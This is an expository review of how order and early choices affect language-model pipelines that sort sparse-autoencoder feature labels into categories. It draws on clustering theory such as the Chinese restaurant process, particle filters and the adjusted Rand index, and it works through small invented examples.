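# Path dependence when language models build taxonomies of neural network features

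## How neural network features are labelled and sorted into categories

A feature taxonomy is a set of named categories into which interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, sort a network's features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that responds to some pattern, such as misspelled words or calculus terms. Current methods find tens or hundreds of thousands of features in one layer of a language model, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers use other language models for much of the work. One model writes a short label for each feature, and often a model also sorts the labels into categories. The taxonomy is path dependent if the model would have put the same features into different categories after reading them in a different order or making a different early choice,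 such as the first few category names.

These categories have practical uses. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a browser in which a researcher starts from broad groups of features and works down to single ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses feature labels to choose which features to search and cluster documents by. Circuit tracing looks for the features that contributed to a particular output and draws them as a graph, which is hard to read until someone groups similar features together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, note that annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two researcher-hours. Other papers, such as *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), report on a model's features by category.

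Grouping features also affects how people interpret them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked three developers of a training environment for the board game Diplomacy to rate hypotheses about how a model's play changed during training. Hypotheses from grouped features got a mean helpfulness rating of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for those from single features. The panel was small, and a second user study in the same paper suggests that features that seem helpful may not improve people's understanding and may even mislead them. But if interpretations depend on the groups, researchers should know how much the groups reflect the features and how much they reflect the grouping procedure.

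### Learning the features and labelling them

Researchers usually learn a set of features, have a language model label each one, form categories from the labels, and assign the features to the categories.

For the learning step most of them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Suppose a language model is partway through a text. At a given layer and a given token (a word or piece of a word), its state is a vector x of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write what the SAE does with x in two lines:

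f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc and offset b_enc map x to a much longer vector f, which has one entry per feature, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder computes x̂, an approximation of x, by summing the columns of W_dec, each weighted by the matching entry of f, and adding the offset b_dec. Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x while keeping f sparse, so that typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the whole set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

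Kim and colleagues put the typical dictionary of a single SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen language models. Qwen3-8B alone has 36 layers with about 64,000 features each, or more than two million features in total.

Two settings at this stage shape any taxonomy built later. The first is the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. It determines the SAE's starting weights, and SAEs that start from different weights learn somewhat different features. The second is the dictionary size, which affects granularity, meaning how fine the features or categories are. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 features, so each feature is in effect a category, and the dictionary size sets the number of distinct kinds of reasoning the researchers expect to find.

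Next, a language model called the explainer writes a label for each feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues first ran the language model being studied over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked. The explainer describes what the excerpts have in common, typically in 10 to 20 tokens according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A scoring model can then check how well the label predicts which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of about $200 per million labels, which helps explain why labelling is now usually automated.

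The table below follows eight invented features through these two steps. Its last two columns give two sensible ways of sorting them.

| No. | Text that activates the feature | Label | Category by subject | Category by form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bracket in "print(" or "len(" | opening brackets in Python code | Code | Punctuation |
| 2 | "sort", "append" | names of Python functions | Code | Words |
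| 3 | the marks around "Come in" | quotation marks around speech in novels | Fiction | Punctuation |
| 4 | "said", "replied" | verbs of speaking in novels | Fiction | Words |
| 5 | "250 mg", "40 mg" | drug doses in milligrams | Medicine | Numbers |
| 6 | "amoxicillin", "doxycycline" | names of antibiotics | Medicine | Words |
| 7 | "section 12", "section 4(b)" | section numbers in statutes | Law | Numbers |
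| 8 | "plaintiff", "respondent" | words for parties to a lawsuit | Law | Words |

In a pipeline like that of Paulo and colleagues, the order of the features doesn't affect the labels, because each feature gets its own prompt. The choice of excerpts in the prompt does affect them. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific label that misses part of what the feature does, while excerpts drawn evenly from weak to strong activations can produce a label too broad to mean much. For example, if feature 5 is labelled "drug doses in milligrams" but also responds weakly to "500 g of flour", a wider sample might change the label to "quantities with units", which would make a feature that belonged under Medicine look like one about measurement. Labels also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the explainer, as Feldhus and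 Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

### Three ways of forming categories

A program can sort features by turning each label into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then looking for clusters among the embeddings. A person or a model names the clusters afterwards. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did roughly this with 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2. Their system arranges the embedded labels in levels, with selected "landmark" features standing for whole neighbourhoods at the coarser levels. The user sets the granularity by choosing how many landmarks each level has. Analysts supplied the broad category names.

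Clusters can also be formed without labels. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped the units of a circuit by their attribution profiles, which record how much each input token drives a unit and how much the unit raises or lowers each candidate output. They chose the number of clusters by hand, reporting tests with 16 and with 64, and had language models describe the finished clusters. Because a program computed the clusters before any label existed, a misleading label could not distort the grouping.

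The order of the items has few ways to affect the clusters in this design, because the embedding of "names of antibiotics" is the same wherever it stands in the file and the clustering program receives all the items at once. Order can still matter in the last stage of Arora and colleagues' clustering, which uses k-means, an algorithm that places each item with the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its items, and repeats. Implementations commonly choose the first centres at random from among the items. If the program picks them by row number, shuffling the rows while keeping the random seed gives it different starting points, just as a new random seed would. Seed labels, meaning example categories supplied before processing starts, can't have any effect until the naming stage.

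A researcher can also paste the whole list of features into a single prompt and ask a model to group them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) prompts a model to write a one-sentence caption for each feature in a list and then cluster features with similar concepts, syntactic roles or meanings. Yan and colleagues, working from labels, had a model rate each candidate feature from 1 to 5 for interestingness, dropped those rated below 3, and prompted a model to group the rest.

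A filter like this is hard to avoid. At 10 to 20 tokens each, the labels of a 262,144-feature dictionary would take up 2.6 to 5.2 million tokens of input.

Even with a list as short as eight features, the model could return either of the two sortings in the table. The order of the labels in the list may affect which one it returns. The categories it writes first may also affect the later ones, because a language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on what it has already written. For example, a first category called "Punctuation" makes "Numbers" a more natural second category than "Medicine". Any example categories in the prompt act as seed labels. The random seed affects the sampling of each token, and granularity depends on whether the instructions ask for a number of groups or just "broad themes".

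*A growing list.* In the remaining design, order can most obviously affect the result. The pipeline reads items in turn and either files each under an existing category or adds a new one. TopicGPT, a system for sorting documents into topics, works roughly this way, and Patel and colleagues apply the design to the features of a circuit. Their pipeline first gives GPT-5 mini the 50 features that most influence the output and asks it to form and name groups. It then presents the remaining features in batches of 50, along with the current groups. In a last pass, the model merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that look misplaced.

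The prompts are designed to make early groups persist. They state that creating a group after the first batch "should be rare". They also instruct the model to prefer narrow groups at the start, because the last pass can merge groups but "cannot recover lost distinctions easily". The instructions also contain some seed labels, giving "say a color" and "say California" as examples of good group names.

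On 15 circuits that people had also annotated, the pipeline sorted an average of 26.9 features into 7.1 groups when it saw only the top 50. Given the full graphs, it sorted 207.5 features into 8.3 groups, so nearly eight times as many features added only about one group. The first batch may fix the taxonomy, or the later features, which are less influential by construction, may bring little that is new. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because every list starts with the same influential features. Without the last pass, the full graphs ended up with 11.1 groups instead of 8.3.

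*Taxi* (2026) uses a more flexible version to sort the steps that AI agents take during a task. The steps arrive in batches in one fixed random order, and after each batch a decision model can trigger splitting a category, merging two, rewriting a description or adding a new category. These revisions should reduce the influence of early items, though how much has to be measured. The stopping rule has the opposite effect. Construction stops once the number of categories has held steady for a few batches and the last batch has created no new one, so the procedure usually uses only part of the sample, and items late in the order may never affect the categories.

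The order in which a growing-list pipeline reads labels could change the taxonomy even when the features and instructions stay the same. Suppose the pipeline reads the eight labels two at a time, starting with 1 and 2. Both mention Python, so the model creates a category called Code. Labels 3 and 4 lead to Fiction, 5 and 6 to Medicine, and 7 and 8 to Law. Now suppose it starts with 1 and 3 instead. These mention a bracket and a quotation mark, so the model creates Punctuation. Labels 5 and 7 come next and mention a dose and a section number, so it creates Numbers. Labels 2 and 4 fit neither category, so it adds Words, and later puts 6 and 8 there as well. Neither taxonomy contains an obvious mistake.

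Assignment, the fourth step, may happen along with the grouping, as it does here, or in a separate pass once the categories are settled. A separate pass introduces its own disagreements, because two careful people could differ on cases such as the opening brackets of feature 1. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o suggested candidate categories and two human experts then assigned each feature, choosing the dominant category where several applied. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, and a third expert decided the rest.

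### Order effects, noise and granularity

*What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (Agrawal, Fu and Menzies, 2016) quotes the usual definition of an order effect, which comes from the machine learning researcher Pat Langley. A learner shows an order effect on a training set if at least two orders of that set lead it to different knowledge structures. Here the learner is the grouping procedure, the training set is the list of features, and the knowledge structure is the taxonomy. Eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and only two of those orders need to produce different taxonomies, so a procedure can show an order effect in Langley's sense and still return the same taxonomy nearly every time.

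Path dependence is a little broader than order dependence, since it also covers other early choices, such as the seed labels. Both terms apply when the items being sorted stay the same. Retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a new set of features, so a different taxonomy after retraining is not enough to show that the sorting is path dependent.

Langley's definition fits best when the learner gives one definite result for each order, but language models often give different results even when the inputs, order and settings are identical. These differences are called run-to-run noise. If the pipeline above had produced subject categories for one order and form categories for the other, a single run of each would not show whether order caused the difference. If someone ran each order ten times and got subject categories in six runs of the first and five of the second, the results would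 be unstable but would show hardly any sign of an order effect. Getting subject categories in all ten runs of the first order and none of the second would be much stronger evidence of one.

Agrawal and colleagues' experiments show how easily the effects of input order get mixed with those of randomness. They studied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics in texts as lists of words that tend to occur together. When they ran it twice on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, shuffling the posts between runs, only 3 of 40 topics kept all nine of their top words, and more than half shared 55% or less of those words with their nearest match. But the method starts from random values, and the runs behind the paper's main stability scores change both the random seed and the order. Some of the variation would presumably have appeared without shuffling.

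Fixing the random seed and the order of the features can make a pipeline return the same taxonomy every time. This consistency can be mistaken for a lack of path dependence, but the taxonomy may still depend heavily on the order chosen.

A procedure that takes items one by one does not always depend on their order. *Incremental cluster validity index-guided online learning for performance and robustness* (2021) describes order dependence as widely known in clustering algorithms of this type, and reports that some of them did better when items arrived class by class and others when the order was random. However, most variants of the paper's own method performed consistently across orders. How much a given pipeline depends on order therefore has to be measured on that pipeline.

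A deliberate change of granularity is another kind of change. Someone who finds four subject categories too many might merge Medicine and Law into a category called Professions, which keeps the features in each original category together. The switch from subject to form also reduced the number of categories from four to three, so the count alone doesn't distinguish the two changes. But the switch happened without any change to the settings, and it split up every original category.

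### Measuring agreement between two taxonomies

What does tell them apart is a comparison of who is grouped with whom. The standard score for this is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is about 0 when two partitions agree no more than chance would produce and exactly 1 when they are identical. It works on pairs of items. Let S be the number of pairs that sit together in both partitions, A the number that sit together in the first, B the number in the second, and N the number of all possible pairs. If the groups kept their sizes but their members were drawn at random, the expected value of S would be E = AB/N. The ARI is then

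ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

For example, one run might divide six items into {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}, and another into {a,b} and {c,d,e,f}. Each group of three contains three pairs, so the first partition has A = 6 pairs. The group of two contains one pair and the group of four contains six, so the second has B = 7. Four pairs are together in both partitions: ab, de, df and ef. Six items form N = 15 possible pairs, so the number of shared pairs expected by chance is E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and (A + B)/2 is 6.5. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Moving the single item c lowers the score this much because it breaks two of the original pairs and creates three new ones, a large change among only six items.

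No two of the eight invented features share a category in both the taxonomy by subject and the taxonomy by form. S is 0, A is 4, B is 8 and N is 28, which gives an ARI of about −0.24, somewhat below the value expected by chance. Both taxonomies are still reasonable, because a low ARI shows only that two partitions differ, not which of them, if either, is wrong.

Merging Medicine and Law gives group sizes of 2, 2 and 4, the same as in the taxonomy by form, but keeps all four original pairs together. The ARI against the subject categories is about 0.59. The ARI can therefore distinguish a merger from a reshuffle, but a merger still lowers it considerably, even though no features that were grouped together have been separated. An ARI of 0.59 between two runs could reflect real disagreement about which features belong together or just a difference in how finely each run divided the list. Readers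 need the number and sizes of the categories as well as the score to tell which. The ARI also ignores category names, so two runs that put features 5 and 6 together count as fully agreeing about them even if one calls the category Medicine and the other calls it Health.

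## What Bayesian clustering theory says about order

Statisticians studied a process similar to the growing-list pipeline decades before anyone used language models to sort features. Items arrive one at a time, and each either joins an existing group or starts a new one. The choice follows a probability formula, so it is possible to work out exactly when arrival order matters. Order affects the results of most practical procedures for finding the groups, even when the underlying model of how groups form doesn't depend on order at all.

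### The Chinese restaurant process

The standard formula defines the Chinese restaurant process, which takes its name from a picture of customers who walk into a restaurant one by one and choose tables. When item i arrives, i − 1 items already sit in groups. The new item joins a group of n_k members with probability

n_k / (i − 1 + α)

and opens a group of its own with probability

α / (i − 1 + α)

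where α is a positive number that the user sets. Large groups attract more newcomers than small ones, and a larger α produces more groups.

With three items and α = 1, the probability that items 1 and 2 end up together and item 3 ends up alone is 1/6 for both the arrival order 1, 2, 3 and the order 1, 3, 2. In the first order, item 2 joins item 1 with probability 1/2, and item 3 then opens a new group with probability 1/3. In the second, item 3 opens a new group with probability 1/2, and item 2 then joins item 1 with probability 1/3.

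The same thing happens with any number of items. For N items in K groups of sizes M_1 to M_K, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, give the probability of the partition as

P(partition) = α^K × (M_1 − 1)! × … × (M_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)]

Each new group contributes a factor of α. A group that grows to M_k members also contributes the factors 1, 2, …, M_k − 1, whichever members arrive first. The denominator depends only on how many items have arrived. Changing the order of arrival therefore rearranges the factors without changing their product. This property, called exchangeability, means that the model gives a grouping the same probability whatever order its items arrive in.

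Exchangeability means that the order of the items doesn't change the probability of any grouping, but a single run still depends heavily on its own early draws. If items 1 and 2 happen to land together, item 3 joins them with probability 2/3, and if they land apart, the three can never share a group. The process therefore has no order effect, but it is path dependent in the wider sense that early choices shape the result. The same could be true of a language model that sorts features. Shuffling the features might make no difference on average, even if the first few categories in each run influence everything after them.

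### Adding data, and approximating the answer

The Chinese restaurant process takes no account of what the items are like. A Dirichlet process mixture adds this. It assumes that each group has characteristics of its own, such as a typical location or a typical rate of some property, and that these generate the group's members. By Bayes' rule,

P(partition | data) ∝ P(partition) × m(group 1) × … × m(group K)

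Here m(group) is the probability of the data in that group, averaged over all the characteristics the group might have. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on order, so the exact posterior (the probability of each partition given the data) is the same whatever order the items arrive in.

In an invented example, labels a and b mention code, label c doesn't, and nothing else about them is recorded. If every rate of mentioning code is equally plausible for a group beforehand, a group with r labels that mention code and s that don't has m = r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. With α = 0.8, the exact posterior gives 32.5% to a single group of all three labels and 26.0% to the partition {a,b},{c}, with the rest spread over the other three partitions.

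Three items can be partitioned in five ways, eight in 4,140, and ten in 115,975, so nobody can list every partition of a dictionary of 16,384 features. Programs have to approximate, and the approximation makes the result depend on the order of the items again.

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed an early approximation as part of his "rational model" of how people learn categories. Sanborn and colleagues recount that Anderson had arrived at the Dirichlet process mixture independently. His model's coupling probability c, the chance that any two items belong together, corresponds to α = (1 − c)/c. Anderson wanted a procedure that a person could plausibly carry out as items arrive. For each new item, the procedure multiplies the restaurant probability of every possible group by how well the item fits there, then permanently assigns the item to the group with the highest product.

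Each of the three labels is scored for joining a group by multiplying the group's size by the predicted probability of a match. If r labels in the group mention code and s don't, that probability is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) for a label that mentions code and (s + 1)/(r + s + 2) for one that doesn't. Opening a new group always scores α × 1/2 = 0.4. In the order a, b, c, label b joins a with a score of 0.67. Label c then joins them because its score, 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, is higher than 0.4. In the order a, c, b, label c scores only 0.33 for joining a, so it opens its own group, and label b then joins a. Anderson's rule therefore always returns one partition for the first order and a different one for the second, although neither has a majority of the exact posterior probability.

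A particle filter is less rigid and carries forward a set of candidate partitions, called particles. When an item arrives, the filter lists every way to add it to each particle, weights each resulting partition by the product that Anderson's rule uses, and draws the next set of particles at random in proportion to those weights. With one particle, the filter works like Anderson's rule but draws at random instead of taking the maximum. The table shows what each procedure does with the three labels.

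| Partition | Exact posterior | One particle, order a, b, c | One particle, order a, c, b | Anderson's rule, order a, b, c | Anderson's rule, order a, c, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 32.5% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 100% | 0% |
| {a,b},{c} | 26.0% | 27.8% | 26.0% | 0% | 100% |
| {a,c},{b} | 13.0% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| {b,c},{a} | 13.0% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| {a},{b},{c} | 15.6% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |

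Drawing at random, as the one-particle filter does, removes nearly all of the order effect here, but two runs on the same order often give different answers. Anderson's rule always gives the same answer for a given order, though that answer depends strongly on the order.

Using more particles removes the remaining order effect. In the order a, b, c, the filter places a and b before c arrives. Of 1,000 particles, about 625 put a and b together and 375 keep them apart. Label c fits the particles that keep them apart slightly better, because the weights of its possible placements add up to 1.07 for those particles and 0.9 for the others. When the filter draws its next 1,000 particles, about 584 therefore come from particles with a and b together and 416 from particles with them apart, and the proportions of the five partitions match the exact values. This correction can't happen with a single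 particle, because there is no other partition whose share a later item could increase.

Sanborn and colleagues compared the procedures in much the same way, using three items with three yes-or-no properties each. They ran a one-particle filter and a 100-particle filter 10,000 times each. The 100-particle results were almost indistinguishable from the exact posterior. The average over the one-particle runs was slightly biased, but much closer to the posterior than the output of Anderson's rule.

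Three items are an easy case, though. Snell, Bencomo and Griffiths (2023), in *A Metalearned Neural Circuit for Nonparametric Bayesian Inference*, list the need for many particles among the method's major shortcomings. Repeated redrawing can also fill the set with copies of a few partitions, as Saeedi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2014) point out in *Variational Particle Approximations*, and many copies of one partition are no better than a single particle.

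Gibbs sampling avoids the problem by revisiting earlier decisions. The program takes one item out of its group, draws a new place for it given where all the others are, and repeats this many times for every item. This is valid because exchangeability lets the program treat any item as though it had arrived last. After enough rounds, the partitions come from the exact posterior, and the order in which the items arrived no longer matters. But the program needs all the items before it can start.

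### Four points on a line

The order effect also occurs in a clustering rule that uses no probabilities. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, showed that Gibbs sampling for a Dirichlet process mixture reduces to a simple rule as the assumed spread of each group shrinks toward zero. Each point joins the group with the nearest mean, or starts a new group if its squared distance from that mean exceeds a threshold λ. They note that the result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the points.

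Suppose the points are 0, 19, 31 and 50, and they arrive one at a time. Each point joins the group with the nearest mean if that mean is within 25 (so λ = 25² = 625), and otherwise starts a new group. A group's mean changes as each point joins it.

| Order | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 19, 31, 50 | 19 joins 0 (mean 9.5); 31 is 21.5 away and joins (mean 16.7); 50 is 33.3 away and opens a group | {0,19,31},{50} |
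| 50, 31, 19, 0 | 31 joins 50 (mean 40.5); 19 is 21.5 away and joins (mean 33.3); 0 is 33.3 away and opens a group | {19,31,50},{0} |
| 0, 50, 19, 31 | 50 opens a group; 19 joins 0 (mean 9.5); 31 is 21.5 from that mean and 19 from 50, so it joins 50 | {0,19},{31,50} |

The first two results come from the same rule, points and threshold, but their adjusted Rand index is −0.33, which is worse than chance agreement. If a distance of exactly 25 counts as within 25, 12 of the 24 possible orders give the even split, and 6 give each of the two lopsided splits.

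Of the three partitions, the even split is best under the objective that underlies Kulis and Jordan's rule. This objective is the sum of the points' squared distances from their group means, plus λ for each group, and lower is better. The even split scores 1,611 and both lopsided partitions score 1,739. Like the exact posterior, the objective doesn't depend on order, but the one-pass search fails to find the even split half the time.

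Kulis and Jordan's full algorithm makes repeated passes over the data until nothing changes, but the extra passes don't remove the effect of order here. Starting from {0,19,31},{50}, with means of 16.7 and 50, every point is already closest to its own group's mean, including 31, so a second pass moves nothing. Their algorithm normally begins with all the points in one group, and these four points would stay there, because none is more than 25 from the overall mean of 25. That partition scores 1,947, the worst of those mentioned here. The starting arrangement can therefore matter as much as the order.

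The threshold affects whether order matters, as well as how many groups form. With a threshold distance of 15, all 24 orders give {0},{19,31},{50}. With a threshold of 60, they all give a single group. The order effect appears at 25 because the points 19 and 31 could each reasonably join more than one group. A taxonomy that is stable under reordering at one granularity may therefore be unstable at another, so a researcher who changes the granularity would need to test again.

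In *Fast approximate inference for variable selection in Dirichlet process mixtures*, Crook, Gatto and Kirk (2019) build on a fast algorithm that, like Anderson's rule, assigns each item once, to its most probable group. To reduce the dependence on order, they run it on many random orders and can then keep the partition that scores best under the statistical model. They report that ten orders are enough in practice. In the example with four points, half the orders lead to the best partition, so ten random orders would all miss it about once in a thousand tries.

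Another option is to choose the order deliberately. *Fast search for Dirichlet process mixture models* (2009) describes a search method whose results depend on order and recommends sorting the data by increasing marginal likelihood (roughly, the least typical items first). A sensible order may well give better groups than an arbitrary one, but the groups still depend on the order chosen. The same is true when Patel and colleagues start with the features that most influence a circuit's output.

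### How far a growing list resembles a one-particle filter

A growing-list pipeline is structured roughly like a one-particle filter. It keeps a single set of categories and compares each new label with the categories that earlier labels produced, with no alternative set that a later label could support. The pipeline resembles the one-particle filter if the program samples the language model's output at random, but is closer to Anderson's rule if the program always takes the most probable output.

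Researchers sometimes turn off random sampling to make a pipeline repeatable. If the analogy holds, this could convert run-to-run noise into an order effect, as in the table above. Patel and colleagues' instruction that new groups should be rare after the first batch also has a similar effect to a low α, although no numerical parameter controls it.

The most important limit to the likeness is that the pipeline has no stated likelihood. A language model gives a probability to every word it writes, but nobody has specified what the correct probabilities of the partitions would be. Particle filters are guaranteed to approach the exact posterior as the number of particles grows, but the pipeline has no posterior to approach. A researcher can run a pipeline 100 times on one order and count how often each partition appears, but those counts describe the pipeline under that order and may not match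 the counts under another. In the three-label example, the correction from 625 particles to 584 relied on weights that measured how well each partition fitted label c, and the pipeline has no such weights.

Trying many orders and keeping the best partition has the same difficulty, because it requires a score for comparing partitions. Researchers could ask another language model to rate the finished taxonomies, or measure how well the categories predict something useful, but the partition they keep would then depend on which score they chose.

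A mixture model summarizes each group from its members, so the summary changes as members join. In the four-point example, the mean of the first group moved from 0 to 16.7 in two steps. A category in a growing list, however, is mainly a name, perhaps with a description, and it stays the same until something rewrites it. If the first few labels produce a category called "Punctuation", twenty later labels about numbers and symbols won't gradually turn it into "Non-alphabetic text". Early items could therefore have more influence in a growing list than in the statistical model. *Taxi* can rewrite its category descriptions after each batch, which should weaken this effect.

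Pipelines can also do things that a single particle can't. They usually read labels in batches, so labels within a batch can influence one another in both directions. Many also have a step that merges categories. Merging helps when the order has produced two categories for the same thing, but it can't separate items that were wrongly grouped. For example, merging the two groups in {0,19,31},{50} gives one group of four. Reaching the even split {0,19},{31,50} requires moving 31 on its own. Patel and colleagues' last pass can do this because it is allowed to move features that look misplaced.

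Some pipelines go further and reassign every label once the list of categories is complete. This resembles one more pass of Kulis and Jordan's algorithm with the group means held fixed. It should help labels that came up before a suitable category existed, and if each label gets its own prompt, the order of the labels can't affect this step directly. But the categories still come from the first pass. In the four-point example, a second assignment changed nothing because the first pass had left each point closest to the mean of its own group. Category names could have the same effect. If the list contains Punctuation, Numbers and Words, reassigning the eight invented features from the previous section will never produce Code, Fiction, Medicine and Law.

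The theory therefore gives good reason to expect order effects in growing-list pipelines, and some idea of which design choices should reduce them, but it can't predict how large the effects are.

### The number of groups

Even an exact Bayesian answer, which has no order effect, depends on α. The number of groups expected before seeing any data is the sum of each item's probability of opening a new group. For 16,384 items, the size of a small SAE dictionary, this is about 10 with α = 1 and about 75 with α = 10. The data can raise or lower the number, and an analyst can also learn α from the data, as Crook and colleagues do. But someone still has to choose either α or the method for learning it, and exchangeability doesn't determine that choice, because every value of α gives a posterior that is independent of order.

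Changes in the partition can matter less for prediction than for a taxonomy. In *A More Rational Model of Categorization* (2006), Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro computed exact predictions of an item's missing property for a classic experiment with six training items. The predictions changed little across coupling probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75, which correspond to values of α from 3 down to 0.33. Predictions average over many partitions, so they can stay steady while the partitions change. A published taxonomy is usually a single partition, without this averaging.

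*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves that a wide range of Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α do not reliably find the right number of groups, however much data they are given. If the data come from t sources of the kind the model assumes, the posterior probability of exactly t groups does not converge to 1 as the data accumulate. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives a starker case. All the data come from a single bell curve, the model assumes bell curves of the correct width, and the posterior probability of one group goes to 0.

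This follows from the restaurant formula. With α = 1 and n items, the prior probability of one group containing everything is 1/n. Each partition that splits off one item and keeps the rest together has probability 1/(n(n − 1)). There are n such partitions, one for each item that could sit alone, so together they have probability 1/(n − 1), slightly more than the probability of no split. More data doesn't change this balance. Unless the data count strongly against a lone item, the posterior will always give non-negligible probability to splitting one off.

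In practice the error usually takes the form of a few tiny extra groups. In a typical result shown by Miller and Harrison, the model sorts simulated data from four sources into four large groups and two very small ones. Analysts often delete such groups by hand, but when Miller and Harrison wrote, it was an open question whether this reliably recovers the true number. They began from a real example, in which researchers used this kind of model on genetic data from 216 impalas to infer how many distinct populations the animals belonged to. The number mattered because conservation officials may rely on such studies.

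Miller and Harrison fault the use of Dirichlet process mixtures to count sources, not the mixtures themselves, which remain very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. An analyst who wants the number of sources can put a prior on that number directly. This recovers the number if the model's other assumptions are right, but they expect real data to violate those assumptions. A later paper, *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), generalises the inconsistency results.

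A taxonomy can be free of order effects and still be wrong. The exact posterior over partitions is the same for every order of the impalas, but it can include populations that don't exist. Correctness is even harder to judge for neural network features, since they may have no true number of categories. Reducing order effects removes one arbitrary influence on the taxonomy, but a small order effect isn't evidence that the categories are right.

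### Are language models' own predictions exchangeable?

The theory would apply more directly if language models behaved like exchangeable Bayesian models. Several researchers have proposed that they do, at least approximately, during in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. If this were exactly true for examples with no natural order, shuffling them would not change the model's predictions.

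Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen n items. Its prediction for the next item should equal its prediction for an item further ahead, averaged over everything the model might generate in between:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n)

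Under the Chinese restaurant process, the next item and the one after it are equally likely to join a given existing group. If items 1 and 2 share a group and α = 1, item 3 joins them with probability 2/3. Item 4 joins with probability 3/4 if item 3 did and 2/4 if it didn't, which averages to 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3. Generating an item adds no new information, so it shouldn't change the forecast on average. Checking a model for this equality can rule out exchangeability but can't prove it.

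Falck and colleagues tested language models on three kinds of simple artificial data for which they knew the correct Bayesian answer: zeros and ones with a fixed probability of a one (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model read the observed items and then generated many possible continuations. The researchers checked whether the average generated value drifted along the continuation and whether one generated value helped predict later changes. They compared the results with the range that a real Bayesian model produces under the same procedure.

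The property mostly held for short continuations of zeros and ones. Most models stayed within the Bayesian range after 50 observed items and 25 generated ones, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common with 100 generated items. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data, with 100 observed and 50 generated items. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient texts. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

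The failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step would do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers limited the lengths and removed outliers for this reason. The failures on the bell-curve data and patient texts are harder to explain this way because those continuations were fairly short.

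The models behind these results date from 2020 to 2023, and the strongest of them are several generations behind those of late 2026. Two replies have since shifted the question from whether models violate exchangeability to how much harm the violation does and how long it lasts.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that reordering examples changes a model's predictions. They measure the cost in bits, as the extra code length that a forecaster pays for using the model's probabilities instead of the correct Bayesian ones. For a randomly chosen order, this cost splits into two parts:

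cost of one order = cost of the prediction averaged over orders + J

The term J measures the extra loss from using one arbitrary order. It is never negative, and it is zero when order makes no difference. After 256 examples of zeros and ones, the total extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version, after the researchers mixed in 1% of a uniform guess to avoid extreme values. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

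These penalties are small, but they matter more to a pipeline that builds categories than to a forecaster. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how far predictions can differ between orders when the average penalty is low. With a penalty of 0.020 bits, their inequality still allows a typical difference of up to about 0.17 in probability between two orders. This is an upper bound, and the real differences may be much smaller. A forecaster who is slightly off on one prediction incurs a small penalty, and the error doesn't affect later predictions. But in a growing list of categories, a shift of a few percentage points can put a borderline label in a new category, which is then an option for every later label.

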